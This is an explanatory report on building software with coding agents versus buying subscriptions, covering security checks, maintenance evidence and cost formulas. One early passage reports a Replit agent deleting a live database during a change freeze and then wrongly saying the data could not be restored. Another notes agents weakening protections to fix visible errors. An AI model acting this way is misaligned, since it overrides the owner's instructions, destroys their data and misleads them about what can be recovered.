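Symbiotic Security's *Your Lovable App Is Probably Exposed. Here's How to Check* (2026) describes a worse case from March 2026, in which an app hosted on Lovable exposed the personal data of more than 18,000 users, some of them minors. The researcher Taimur Khan found that the database rules were off and that the login check was backwards, so it blocked real users and admitted strangers. Makers naturally test their own access, but they also need to test whether the app keeps other people out. According to Symbiotic Security, the platform officially replied that security is the user's responsibility.

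In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted his live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to stop all changes. It then wrote that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back.

Masad called the deletion unacceptable. He said Replit was automatically separating the development database from the live one, improving its restore function, and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. In a post that NDTV quotes, he also said Replit kept backups that a user could restore with one click, so the agent's answer to Lemkin about its own platform was wrong. The instruction to freeze changes didn't stop the agent, which was still able to make them. An owner should let the agent work only on a copy of the data and know how to restore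 a backup without its help.

### The checks, in order

The recruiters can do all these checks without reading code. They should use invented candidates until the sixth step, so that no real CV is exposed if outsiders can get into the tool.

1. **Known answers.** Enter about twenty invented candidates and write down what the tool should show for each before looking. Include two people with the same name, someone who applied twice, a name with an accent and a missing CV. Ong and colleagues recommend such edge cases because they reveal assumptions hidden in the code.
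2. **Who can see what.** Write the rules in plain words. Recruiters see everyone, interviewers see only the candidates they are due to meet, and nobody else sees anything. Then log in as an interviewer and look for someone else's candidate. Open the tool, and a candidate's page, in a browser that isn't logged in.
3. **Behind the screens.** The second check can miss a fault like the one at Lovable, so check the app's publishing setting and run the host's security scan if it has one. Lovable has one that can also fix some faults automatically, according to *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025). Then give the code to a different company's agent, and ask it to list every place that holds personal data, say who can read each, and test that a stranger can't. It should also look for passwords, keys and backup files among the code. Deng and colleagues found one owner who had published a backup containing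 users' names, email addresses and scrambled passwords.
4. **Backup and restore.** Back up the data, delete a few candidates, and restore the backup into a separate copy. Count the records and open a CV. Keep one backup where the agent has no access.
5. **Failed connections.** Turn off the wifi while saving a note, and give the tool a wrong key for the hiring platform. It should report that it can't connect and show when it last updated. An empty list is dangerous because a recruiter may think that nobody has applied. After reconnecting, check that the tool saved the note once, not twice.
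6. **Real data, a little at a time.** Load fifty real candidates first and check them against the originals, as with any export. Practise a deletion request too, and find out how long a deleted person stays in the backups.
7. **After every change.** Repeat the first three checks. About 8 per cent of the faults in the audit of 200 apps appeared when an agent fixed a visible error or added a feature by weakening a protection. The agent can turn most of these checks into automatic tests, so that repeating them costs little during later repairs.

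A tool that passes its tests may still have faults, since no set-up in the replay experiment prevented all of them. Deng and colleagues advise owners to treat generated apps as prototypes and not to expose them casually to real users. Hiring a professional for an hour or two would be a small expense for the recruiters compared with the trouble a leak would cause. They could also reduce the risk of a leak by keeping the tool on the company's private network, or by leaving the CVs in the hiring platform and reading them through a live connection.

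### Passing the risk to a vendor

Many companies would rather not test and secure their own tools. INSEAD Knowledge's *Will AI Eat SaaS for Lunch?* argues that large companies buy software partly to transfer risk. Along with the code, they get a vendor's security certificates, its compliance with industry standards, and a promise of compensation if it breaks privacy law. If a company's home-made system leaks data, it has no vendor to sue. A vendor also spreads the cost of security and development over its customers, while a company that builds its own tool would have to pay for both certification and liability insurance itself. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act also legally requires manufacturers of software products to build in security, as Lawfare explains. A company that writes its own tool has no manufacturer to hold to that requirement.

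The argument is strongest where an auditor or regulator insists on an independent certificate. Elsewhere, the contract may transfer less risk than it seems to. Vendors commonly cap their liability, often at about a year's fees. Under European privacy law, the hiring company remains answerable to its candidates even when a vendor stores the CVs. Many buyers also don't check their vendors closely. ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, describes a survey of British businesses and charities in which fewer than a third had formally assessed their suppliers.

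Vendors also suffer breaches. SC Media UK's *Vibe Coding Risks Are Real* reports that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. It also cites research by Checkmarx, which sells security testing, in which 75 per cent of firms admitted that they frequently or sometimes release code they know is vulnerable. According to Borecraft (2026), outsiders could read the code and chat history of older projects on Lovable in April 2026, and Lovable at first denied that this was a breach.

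A vendor is a more attractive target because one break-in can reach all its customers, but it also employs people to detect break-ins. Nobody at the hiring company will be watching the recruiters' tool overnight. In March 2026, technical leaders at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called vibe coding an "intolerable risk" for many organisations for now, but thought it might eventually change software as much as SaaS had, Computer Weekly reports. The centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, told a conference that hand-written software is "consistently vulnerable" too, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*.

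### Proofs that a computer can check

Agents may also erode the vendors' advantage in security. A test tries a program on some inputs, whereas a formal proof covers every possible input within stated limits. Writing such proofs used to take experts years, so very little software had them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem had Claude write proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Claude found bugs that years of use had not revealed, which weakens the argument that only long use makes software trustworthy.

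The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program passes data into a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the compiled program will finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. They assume that a mathematical model of the processor and operating system is accurate.

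A valid proof doesn't support the intended claim if that claim was translated wrongly. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from research on AI systems that translate mathematics into a form a computer can check. One system was given the deliberately false step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. The system's translation made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. The computer would accept the proof, but it would show nothing about the original claim. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells expert help with such proofs, but readers can check the example themselves.

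None of the proofs for the 123 libraries covers who may read a CV. A proof that a library won't crash helps everyone who uses it, including vendors and people building their own tools, because a crash means the same thing to all of them. The rule that interviewers see only the candidates they are due to meet is specific to one company. It is precise enough for an agent to try to prove that the tool follows it, but the recruiters would first have to decide how it applies when an interview is cancelled or an interviewer leaves. They are better placed to decide that than a programmer would be.

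In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about proofs but thinks correctness gets harder to define the closer software comes to its users. He also prefers evidence that a person can check. Few people can tell whether a proof rests on the right definitions, but a recruiter can log in as an interviewer and know the tool is broken if it shows another interviewer's candidate.

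## Keeping the tool working

The shop's picture tool and the recruiters' candidate database may both pass every test on the day they go into use. But the phone that takes the photographs, the hiring platform, the staff and the number of records will all change, and any of these changes can break a program even if its code stays the same. Programmers use the word "maintenance" for both the repairs and the improvements made after a program goes into use.

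### What forces a change

| What changes | Example | What the owner notices |
|---|---|---|
| A library or operating system | The shop's new phone saves photographs in a new format | An error message, often just after an update |
| A connection | The hiring platform renames a field in its API | A blank column or an empty list |
| The host | A hosting company ends its free plan | An email with a deadline, then a dead page |
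| The need | The web designer now wants every picture in two sizes | A request, though the tool runs as before |
| The users | A second office starts using the recruiters' tool | Clashing edits, and questions about who may see what |
| The data | Open applications grow from 80 to 130 | Slower pages, or missing records |
| Nothing, because the fault was there from the start | The tool merges two candidates with the same name | A wrong result, perhaps months later |

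Changes that produce an error message are usually the easiest to deal with, because the owner knows when the tool stopped working and can paste the message to an agent. Growing data can do more harm, because the tool can fail without an error message. If the agent tested the recruiters' tool with 80 open applications, it may not have written code to fetch more than the first 100, the most the hiring platform's API returns at once. Once there are 130, the tool leaves out 30 applicants, but the list still looks normal to the recruiters.

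Sometimes the owner has to move a working tool because the service it was built on closes. In December 2026, PYMNTS's *The Vibe-Coding Boom Has Its First Casualties* reported that three app-building services, Mocha, Anything and Rocket, were shutting down, and that customers would have to move their apps to avoid disruption. Some of Anything's customers now probably need new hosting, and perhaps a new database and login.

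### Is maintenance most of the cost?

Sceptics often say that maintenance makes up 60 to 90 per cent of the cost of software, so an agent that writes the first version for almost nothing saves only the smaller part. *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark of agents' maintenance work, presents 60 to 80 per cent as settled knowledge. The evidence is much older. *Software Maintenance*, a set of university course notes, traces the idea to a 1976 estimate by the software engineer Barry Boehm and advises readers not to rely on the exact figure.

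Koskinen's *Software Maintenance Costs* (2015) lists maintenance shares from eight sources dated 1979 to 2000, ranging from just over 50 per cent to more than 90. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because some are shares of all software spending, one is a share of the information systems budgets of very large American companies, and one is a share of staff time in 487 organisations. DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance* criticises later writers for repeatedly repackaging a few early studies of this kind.

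According to Koskinen, about three quarters of this maintenance goes on enhancements, which include adapting a program to new circumstances. If 75 of every 100 hours spent on a program are maintenance, about 56 go on improving or adapting it and about 19 on everything else, chiefly faults. The only user of a tool can skip improvements that a company with thousands of users would find hard to refuse, but still has to adapt the tool to changes such as a new photo format.

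Upkeep's share of the total work is also misleading for a tool that an agent wrote. Suppose the shop's tool took three hours to build and needs ten minutes of attention a month for three years. That is six hours of upkeep, or 67 per cent of the total, which is within the sceptics' range. If a programmer had written the same tool by hand in 60 hours, the same six hours would be 9 per cent. The share is higher for the agent's tool only because building it took less time. So the sceptics' claim may well hold for small self-built tools without being a reason to avoid them. The owner needs to know how many hours upkeep will take and who will do it.

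### A dropped Jira replacement and a family app

On 14 March 2026 Neha Kalani posted that an employee at the start-up where her sister works had built a replacement for Jira, a widely used program for tracking tasks and bugs. The company had dropped Jira and two similar products, Linear and Trello. Kalani wrote that the new tool was "faaar better" than Jira and just as detailed, and that the employee who built it led quality assurance and wasn't a developer. On 27 July she posted that the company had gone back to Linear because maintaining the tool was taking time away from people's actual work.

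The posts are second-hand, and they leave out how many people used the tracker, what kept needing attention and how many hours it took. Nothing in them suggests that the tool was bad, and it seems to have worked for four and a half months, which is longer than most demonstrations need to work.

Robin Sloan, a novelist who also programs, has had a very different experience. He, his parents and his sister used to keep in touch through Tapstack, an app for sending short-lived photos and videos, which announced in autumn 2019 that it was closing. *An app can be a home-cooked meal* (Sloan, 2020) describes the replacement, BoopSnoop, which he wrote by hand in about a week, spending half of that time on Apple's permissions. The app shows the view from the phone's camera, and a tap sends a picture to the others while a press sends a video. It relies heavily on a free camera component and keeps the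 messages in a little rented storage at Amazon. It has no login because the four family members are its only users.

Sloan has added notes to the essay almost every year since. By February 2022 he had added one feature, at his mother's request. In February 2025 he reported that he had "changed literally nothing in the app", which the family still used. In *Welcome to puzzlespace* that September, Sloan (2025) listed sending app notifications to his family among the jobs his small scripts do, so the app was apparently still running.

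BoopSnoop has still needed some upkeep. Sloan distributes it through TestFlight, so he has to replace each build within 90 days. His notes give the build number as 26 in February 2024 and 30 a year later, and four builds a year is almost exactly what an unchanged app needs to stay available. If each build takes him half an hour, upkeep would take ten hours over five years. Writing the app took about forty, so upkeep would be a fifth of the total time.

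BoopSnoop has four users who like it the way it is, but a company's tracker has to match how the company works. Every new hire, team or product can lead to a request for changes, and anyone annoyed by the tool can complain to its maker in person. If BoopSnoop fails, four people miss a picture, while a fault in the tracker can hold up the whole company because everybody relies on the tasks that accumulate in it.

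The start-up could also buy Linear at any time, whereas Sloan couldn't return to Tapstack because it no longer existed. Sloan's app would probably have needed about as little maintenance if an agent had written it for the same four users, so its success may not be due to his having written the code himself and knowing what every part does. The two anecdotes differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

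*29651 tasks later* describes how one person moved about a hundred tasks from Todoist, a subscription app, into an app of his own as a week's trial. The move went smoothly, but he kept finding bugs and possible improvements, and working on them became something of an obsession. He had no colleagues to satisfy, so the requests for changes were all his own.

### How AI-written code ages

Code can also become harder to change as it grows, and AI-written code has a reputation for this. In *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 266 publications and found that most of the comparable ones reported long-term harm to maintainability. They rated the evidence as weak because some of the others reported the opposite.

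*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), the most careful study of whole projects, compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30 per cent, and complexity, roughly a measure of how many branches and conditions a reader has to follow, rose by 42 per cent, and both increases lasted.

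Much of the extra complexity came from the projects getting bigger, but the adopters' code was still about 9 per cent more complex than growth alone would explain. In He and colleagues' model, doubling a project's complexity cuts the amount of code added later by about 65 per cent. This explains only part of the slowdown, because complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain in speed. He and colleagues think many developers also grew frustrated with Cursor and used it less. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, well before the time when Karpathy says coding agents began to work, so the size of these effects may be different with today's tools.

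Two other studies followed individual pieces of code. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, checked 302,600 AI-written changes and found that 22.7 per cent of the problems those changes introduced were still in the latest version of the project. Nearly nine in ten of all the problems introduced were "code smells", meaning code that works but is awkward to maintain. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, compared agents' code with human code in the same 215 projects and found that people didn't have to change the agents' code any sooner. People changed both kinds of code for much the same reasons. About a third of the changes fixed bugs, and about an eighth adapted the code to something outside the program.

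That is only partly reassuring. Maintainers who review contributions had accepted all the code that Rahman and colleagues tracked, whereas the owner of a vibe-coded tool accepts code without reading it. Code can also survive because people are afraid to change it.

The newest benchmarks are closer to the owner's situation, because they make agents build on their own earlier work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) turned the histories of 140 open-source projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. The agent got each request in a new conversation, changed the code, and decided when it was done. Hidden tests then checked the code, but the agent never saw the results, and it got the next request even if its code had failed.

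Ten current agents completed 95 per cent of the requests when they took them one at a time from a sound starting point, but only 51 per cent of the chains. Some loss is expected, because if every request has a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance of twenty successes in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. In the tests, 39 per cent of the attempts had no misses or breakages, and in others the agent had fixed the problems by the end.

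Agents built on their own code almost as well as on human code when the earlier work was correct, but they did much worse when it contained a mistake that nobody had noticed. Claude Opus 5.5, the best performer, succeeded on the next request 96.5 per cent of the time when there were no failures in the earlier work and 78.1 per cent when there were three or more. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, reached the same conclusion with a different design. In their study, agents did 5.6 percentage points worse when building on their own changes than on the developers', and the gap disappeared when the agent's earlier work still passed all its tests.

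These results are slightly at odds with He and colleagues' finding of lasting complexity. Twenty requests in a row may be too few for tangled code to slow an agent down, and tangled code may hinder agents less than it hinders people. Either way, an unnoticed fault is a greater risk to the tool's owner than tangled code.

### Having the agent do the repairs

The agent that built a tool can already fix many of its faults. When the new phone's photographs won't open, the shop's owner can give the agent one of them and have a working tool again within minutes, using the thirty old test pictures to check that nothing else has broken.

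Having an agent repair a tool works less well when the agent misreads the fault and the owner can't tell. *Vibe Coding in Practice* describes a team of researchers whose code-analysis program stopped displaying its results properly. Each time they asked the assistant to fix it, it added hundreds of lines of code, including new error handlers, connections between parts and debugging panels, but the problem remained. When the researchers read the code, they found that the two halves of the program didn't match in how they exchanged data. That was in 2025, and agents have improved a great deal, but it is still sensible to ask for a diagnosis first and to return to the last good version after a failed fix, so that code from failed fixes doesn't pile up.

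Owners can help an agent more than they might expect by telling it when its work has failed. When Cuadron and Gupta told the agent after each failure that verification had failed, and let it try once more, the share of completed chains rose from 51 to 59 per cent. For the two models on which they tried it, naming the failed test once helped as much as about three rounds of saying only that verification had failed. Mistaken reports did little harm, as rejecting one correct result in ten reduced completion by at most 2 points.

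Users are advised to try each change before asking for the next and to report what they saw. Having a second agent check the work is a poor substitute. When models were asked whether a finished piece of work was correct, they were right 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance.

The recruiters could automate some of the monitoring with a script that compares the tool's applicant count with the platform's every night and emails them if the two differ. It would catch the thirty missing applicants on the first night, but it can detect only the problems someone thought to check for.

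The models are also improving quickly at this kind of work. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, completed 39 per cent of the chains, and Opus 5.5, released in September, completed 67 per cent. Any judgement that agents can't be left alone with a codebase may soon be out of date. Better repairs might still not have saved the start-up's tracker. Its maker could presumably use an agent too, but somebody still had to collect the complaints, decide which ones to act on, explain them and check the results, and the company decided that this person should spend their time on other work.

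### Throwing the tool away

Another reply is that a small tool needs no maintenance if its owner can discard it and have a new one made. Karpathy's exercise dashboard only had to last eight weeks. *The Vibe-it-yourself fallacy*, an essay that otherwise argues for buying software, accepts this for anything that is "more a script than a product", such as a program that reshapes a weekly export nobody else looks at. Sloan prints shipping labels for his magazine orders with such a script. If it failed, he would know at once and could write the labels by hand that day.

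Regeneration also suits the shop's picture tool, because the tool stores nothing between photographs. In two years the owner could give the original description and the test pictures to a better agent and ask for a new program, so those two things matter more than the code. If the owner fixed the holes in pictures of glass vases by chatting with the agent, but never added a vase to the test pictures, the next version may well produce the same holes.

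Rebuilding suits the recruiters much less. Their tool holds years of interview notes, and each new version would have to take over every record without losing or mixing up any. Their colleagues would also have to learn new screens each time. An agent can do the conversion, but the recruiters would have to repeat nearly all the checks, so rebuilding would save them little work compared with repairing. They could make rebuilding easier by keeping the records in the hiring platform, or in a plain database of their own, and replacing only the screens.

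Customers of Mocha, Anything and Rocket who have a description of their app, a few test cases and a recent export of its data can have another service rebuild it if it is simple. Those whose only copies of all three are inside the original service will find the next month much harder.

### Paying someone else to own the problem

A subscription may still be worth paying for when agents can write and repair the code. The essay *Why would people buy software?* argues that customers pay for someone else to take responsibility for a problem. A company that builds everything in-house takes on all of these problems itself, and each one calls for judgement whenever something breaks or an unusual case turns up. *The Vibe-it-yourself fallacy* makes a similar point, citing Amine Saboni of the AI company Pruna.ai, who describes a subscription as a "responsibility contract" under which the vendor takes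 over design, upkeep and security.

The start-up's return to Linear fits this account well. The company liked the tracker it already had, but it paid for Linear so that nobody there would have to think about the tracker.

But a vendor maintains an app only on its own terms. It will fix an outage but won't add a field that only one customer needs, and it can discontinue the app. Tapstack closed, and Commit Swimming's developer withdrew the version that Scheinfeldt relied on. Vendors also make changes that nobody asked for. Sloan (2025), in *Five years of home-cooked apps*, complains that most of the apps he uses have changed as he used them, while his own "are allowed to just: be finished". For a job that never changes, avoiding updates can matter more than having a vendor's support.

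Companies may also be able to have their own apps while others remain responsible for running them. Fowler (2026), in *SaaS Isn’t Dead. Sameness Is*, expects companies to keep paying others to host and secure important software, keep authoritative data, follow changes in regulation and provide support when something breaks. But he doubts that ten thousand companies will keep using much the same application, and imagines one service supporting ten thousand different ones. If he is right, the start-up could one day have its own tracker screens and still get outside support. It would have less to maintain, but would still need a person to decide what the screens should do.

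In most organisations that person is the one who built the tool, which is a risk. Koskinen cites studies in which maintainers spent about half their time just understanding the code. An agent can now cut that time sharply by reading the whole program and explaining it to a newcomer. But it can't explain reasons that were never recorded in the program, such as why the recruiters' tool hides applicants from one particular agency. The tool may also depend on the maker's own card to pay for hosting and on the maker's account for its key to the hiring platform. When the maker leaves and the company closes that account, the tool stops. Sloan's family faces the same risk on a smaller scale, since BoopSnoop would stop working on all four phones within 90 days of his last upload.

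The recruiters could deal with most of this by writing one page of notes. The page should list what the tool is for, which odd rules are deliberate, where the tool runs, who pays for it, which accounts it uses, where the backups are and which tests to run after a change. A colleague should then use the page to restore the tool from a backup while its maker is still around to answer questions.

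## Comparing the cost of building with the cost of buying

The recruiters will spend many working hours testing their tool, moving 4,000 records into it and writing the page of notes before anything breaks. Whether the tool is worth those hours depends on how its cost over several years compares with the subscription's over the same period. Comparing one afternoon of work with a coding agent to one year's subscription bill leaves out much of both totals.

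### Why firms make some things and buy others

Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist when markets can coordinate so much through prices. His answer, in Klotz's summary, was that using a market has its own costs, and that firms arise where organising the work internally costs less. A company that buys software has to find a vendor, agree terms, and check that it gets what it paid for.

The economist Oliver Williamson argued that which jobs a firm is likely to keep in-house depends on how often the job recurs, how hard it is to specify in a contract, and how far the investment is useful only within one relationship, which he called asset specificity. Suppose a factory pays a vendor to adapt an order system to its unusual production line. Nobody else wants that version, and the factory can't run without it, so the vendor can demand more at the next renewal. Economists call this hold-up,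 and it is a reason to do very specialised work in-house.

Klotz thinks coding agents make building worthwhile at a lower degree of specialisation, provided the firm can describe what it wants. IDC (2026), a market research firm, similarly expects a gradual move from buying to building where customers' needs vary widely and legal complexity is low.

Building with an agent is only partly in-house. The firm owns the code but rents the AI that writes it from a supplier that may also see the firm's source code and business rules. Williamson called such mixed arrangements hybrid governance. Klotz thinks the firm replaces its dependence on an app vendor with a weaker dependence on an AI company.

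Saving money alone may also be a poor reason to build in-house. Klotz cites a 2009 review of 191 articles on outsourcing, in which firms that outsourced mainly to cut costs were less satisfied than firms that did so for strategic reasons. Because the review is about outsourcing, it is only weak evidence about firms that bring work in-house.

### The two totals

Malo and colleagues turn the theory into two formulas, for one customer doing one job over *T* months:

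cost of buying = Σ *p* + *I* + *A* + *S*

cost of building = *B* + *V* + *M* + Σ (*h* + *m*) + *λF*

The sign Σ means adding up the monthly amounts over the whole period.

| Term | What it covers | The recruiters' case |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Price each month | Seats on the hiring platform |
| *I* | Integration | Linking the platform to the company's email and calendar |
| *A* | Administration | Adding and removing users, handling renewals |
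| *S* | Lock-in | What the company loses because leaving is hard |
| *B* | Implementation | Describing the tool, supervising the agent, paying for the AI model |
| *V* | Verification | The checks with invented candidates, and a professional's review |
| *M* | Migration | Moving the records and teaching colleagues the new screens |
| *h* | Hosting each month | The rented server, and any AI model the tool uses as it runs |
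| *m* | Maintenance each month | Repairs, changes and the hours spent deciding on them |
| *λF* | Expected cost of failure | The chance of a leak multiplied by what it would cost |

The advertised price often understates *p*. Of the 717 business tools in AIBuilder Marketplace's *SaaS Pricing Transparency Report 2026* (2026), 43 per cent charge for usage on top of the plan and 28 per cent charge extra for add-ons. The site chose which tools to include, so these percentages may not hold for the whole market.

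The other costs of buying can be large too. EconoTimes' *Large Firms Say Vendor Changes Consume 28% of Software Budgets* describes a survey in which technology leaders at large American and British companies attributed an average of 28 per cent of their software budgets to vendor-driven changes, such as upgrades, migrations and new licences. Origina, which commissioned the survey, sells independent support for other companies' software, so it benefits if customers resent these changes.

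Lock-in is the hardest buying cost to measure, but some customers pay to avoid it. According to IT Brew's *Companies are signing shorter more costly software contracts* (2026), Ed Frederici, technology chief of the software company Appfire, pays slightly more to avoid long contracts because he thinks something better than today's AI tools might come up tomorrow. The freedom to leave is evidently worth at least the price difference to him.

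Malo and colleagues let four costs of building vary with the agent's capability: implementation, verification, maintenance and failure. Better agents should lower the cost of implementation, but it is unclear whether they lower the other three, and the evidence on maintenance and security faults is mixed. The formula keeps the cost of migration fixed. That seems too strict for moving records, since an agent can convert a table of candidates in minutes, but about right for the recruiters' colleagues, who will need just as long as before to get used to new screens.

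A job lies inside the substitution frontier for a particular customer when

cost of building + Δ < cost of buying

Here Δ (delta) is the net value of things that are hard to price, such as convenience, control and trust, and it is positive when they favour buying. A payroll manager who wants to be able to call a vendor when something goes wrong has a positive Δ. Sloan, who likes apps that never change, has a negative one. The frontier moves outwards when agents lower the total cost of building and the result is still good enough to use.

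Malo and colleagues present the formulas as a list of what a direct test would have to measure, and don't yet have figures for them. The two examples below use invented figures and a period of 36 months.

### One person and a ten-dollar app

Suppose someone pays $10 a month for a habit tracker, or $360 over three years. They could build their own in 6 hours, including testing it and moving their data. If they value their time at $30 an hour, the build costs $180. Hosting is free, and a failure would cost almost nothing because the tool holds only a list of ticks. That leaves $180, or 6 hours of their time, for upkeep, so building is cheaper only if upkeep takes less than 10 minutes a month.

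Ten minutes a month is two hours a year. Sloan's family app would need that much time if each of its four yearly uploads took him half an hour, so even a program whose code never changes can reach the ten-minute threshold.

Even if an agent built the tool instantly and for free, the whole $360 would cover only 20 minutes of upkeep a month.

Apple's $99 annual fee for keeping a program on an iPhone adds $297 over three years, which is enough to make building more expensive than buying. An agent subscription at $20 a month costs twice as much as the app, so it is worth paying for only if the user has other work for it too.

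The result also depends heavily on how much the builder's time is worth. At $60 an hour, the 6 hours of building use up the entire $360, and any upkeep is a loss. Someone who enjoys making the tool might treat those hours as a hobby and value them at zero. Building is then cheaper as long as they enjoy the work, but they may not enjoy fixing the tool when it breaks.

### Fifty seats at a company

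A company with fifty people on a task tracker at $15 a seat per month would spend $27,000 over three years. If building a replacement took 80 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, it would cost $8,000, and hosting at $50 a month would add $1,800. The remaining $17,200 would pay for 172 hours of upkeep, so building and buying would cost the same if upkeep took about 4.8 hours a month.

Now add a 5 per cent chance, over the three years, of a failure that costs the company $100,000. The expected cost is $5,000, and the break-even falls to about 3.4 hours a month. Other changes to the example have these effects, each taken separately and without the failure:

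| Change to the example | Break-even upkeep per month |
|---|---|
| All fifty people lose two hours, at $50 an hour, learning the new tool | 3.4 hours |
| The vendor cuts its price to $10 a seat | 2.3 hours |
| The build takes 8 hours of staff time, not 80 | 6.8 hours |
| The company uses the tool for only one year | 20 minutes |
| The company has twenty people on the tracker, not fifty | 17 minutes |

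Building the tool ten times faster would allow only two more hours of maintenance a month before building cost more than buying. With a smaller team or a shorter period of use, almost no maintenance time would be left, because the subscription cost grows with every person and every month, while most of the cost of building comes at the start. The start-up that returned to Linear had used its own tracker for four and a half months. At this example's prices, seats for that period would have cost $3,375, less than half the cost of building.

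If the company faces the risk of failure, the lost hours and a vendor that drops its price to $10 all at once, building costs more than buying even if the tool needs no maintenance.

The calculation leaves out integration, administration and lock-in, which all favour building. Each hour a month that staff no longer spend dealing with the vendor is an extra hour they can spend on upkeep. Having more users also favours building, up to a point. A tracker for 500 people saves ten times as much as one for 50, but it also brings more requests, more conflicts between departments and more people who may be unhappy with it.

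Investors at Redpoint, a venture capital firm that backs software companies, reach a very different answer for Slack. SaaStr reports their estimate that Slack costs a company of 1,000 people about $220,000 a year, and that building an equivalent would cost $2 million or more a year and produce something worse. Slack's price per seat, about $18 a month, is close to the one in the example, but Redpoint's estimate is for replacing the whole product. At $100 an hour, $2 million pays for ten people working full-time for a year, which may well be what it takes to match all of Slack. A company that needs only a few channels and a search box would spend much less, but would give up Slack's other features.

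### What the AI model costs

AI companies usually charge for their models by the token, a chunk of text that is often a little shorter than a word. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for business users of Claude Code, who spend an average of $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month. Nine in ten spend less than $30 a day. At the average rate, the fifty-seat company would spend about $130 on AI over its 80 hours, or ten working days, of building, on top of $8,000 in staff time. Running several agents at once would cost more, but the bill would probably still be small compared with the wages.

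Writing the code may not be the largest part of the token bill. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) cites a study of agents working in a team, in which repeated code review used 59.4 per cent of the tokens. An owner who asks for more checking, as the security evidence suggests they should, will pay for more tokens, but the extra few dollars are small compared with the cost of a leak.

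Schieferdecker separates how software is made from how it runs, and how it runs can matter much more for cost. A tracker that an agent wrote as ordinary code costs almost nothing each time somebody opens it. Suppose the company adds a button that has an AI model summarise a task, and each of the fifty staff presses it twenty times a day. That is 21,000 requests over 21 working days. At one cent each, they cost $210 a month, four times as much as the hosting. Over three years the button costs $7,560, nearly as much as the build, and cuts the break-even upkeep from 4.8 hours a month to 2.7.

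The price of a given level of model ability is falling fast. On Aider, a coding benchmark, Malo and colleagues found that the cheapest run to solve at least 60 per cent of the tasks cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025. Schieferdecker cites studies in which Epoch AI estimated a yearly fall of ninefold to several hundredfold, depending on the task. If the tracker's button could keep using a model of the same quality, its cost might become negligible within the three years.

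AI bills don't necessarily fall when prices do, because people move to newer models and give them longer jobs. In *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting*, Palazzolo reports hearing many accounts of large companies renegotiating their annual contracts with AI developers. People who build their own tools with AI still have a supplier to bargain with, as other customers do.

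### Cheap code helps vendors too

Companies that sell apps can use coding agents too. Suppose a vendor spends $200 a year to serve each customer, and a customer would have to spend $20,000 a year to build and run the same app. If agents make both ten times cheaper, the vendor's cost falls to $20 and the customer's to $2,000, which is still a hundred times as much.

But the customer's choice depends on the dollar gap between the two costs, which has shrunk from $19,800 to $1,980. Suppose that a tool built around the way the company works would save its staff $5,000 a year compared with the vendor's standard product. That saving didn't justify spending an extra $19,800 before agents, but it easily covers an extra $1,980 now. In the formula for the substitution frontier, the better fit is a negative Δ that used to be too small to change the choice. Litt's claim that cheaper code flips the choice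 towards building can therefore hold even if the customer remains less efficient than the vendor.

The argument depends on every part of the cost falling. Suppose $5,000 of the customer's $20,000 pays for people to decide what the tool should do, check it and answer questions about it, and agents don't reduce that amount. If the other $15,000 falls to $1,500, building costs $6,500, which is more than the better fit is worth. Whether a company should build may depend more on how much of its cost is people's time than on how cheap the code becomes.

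Vendors can also narrow the difference in fit. Klotz expects them to use AI to offer deeper customisation, although a vendor that runs one shared system for thousands of customers can't let each of them redesign it. He points out that a tool that gives a company an edge is valuable partly because its rivals lack one, and they can now build their own cheaply too. Such a tool is worth less once rivals have their own, while one that saves time on a clumsy approval process keeps its value even if everyone else has one.

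### Do vendors cut their prices?

If a customer could build a good enough replacement for $2,000 a year, a vendor that offers no better fit, support or trust can't charge $3,000 for long. The customer's cost of building limits the price. When building cost $20,000, that limit was usually too high to matter, and competition from other vendors did more to hold prices down. A lower limit would strengthen the threat to build that Hart described.

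Klotz doubts that vendors will pass on their own savings. He expects them to spend the money on AI features and closer links between their products, so customers get more for the same price.

The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI* names Amazon, Microsoft, Figma and Workday among the vendors offering discounts. But the discounts apply to their AI products, and the threat in the headline is that customers will switch to another supplier, not that they will start building their own tools.

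A customer that needs less of a product may not pay less for it. DoiT, which helps companies manage their cloud computing, had been paying for 279 seats on Zendesk, a customer support platform. After automating much of its support, it needed only 175 and expected its bill to drop by about a third. Zendesk's first quote matched the previous year's total because it raised the price per seat by 59 per cent. After DoiT pushed back, Zendesk's next offer was about 10 per cent lower.

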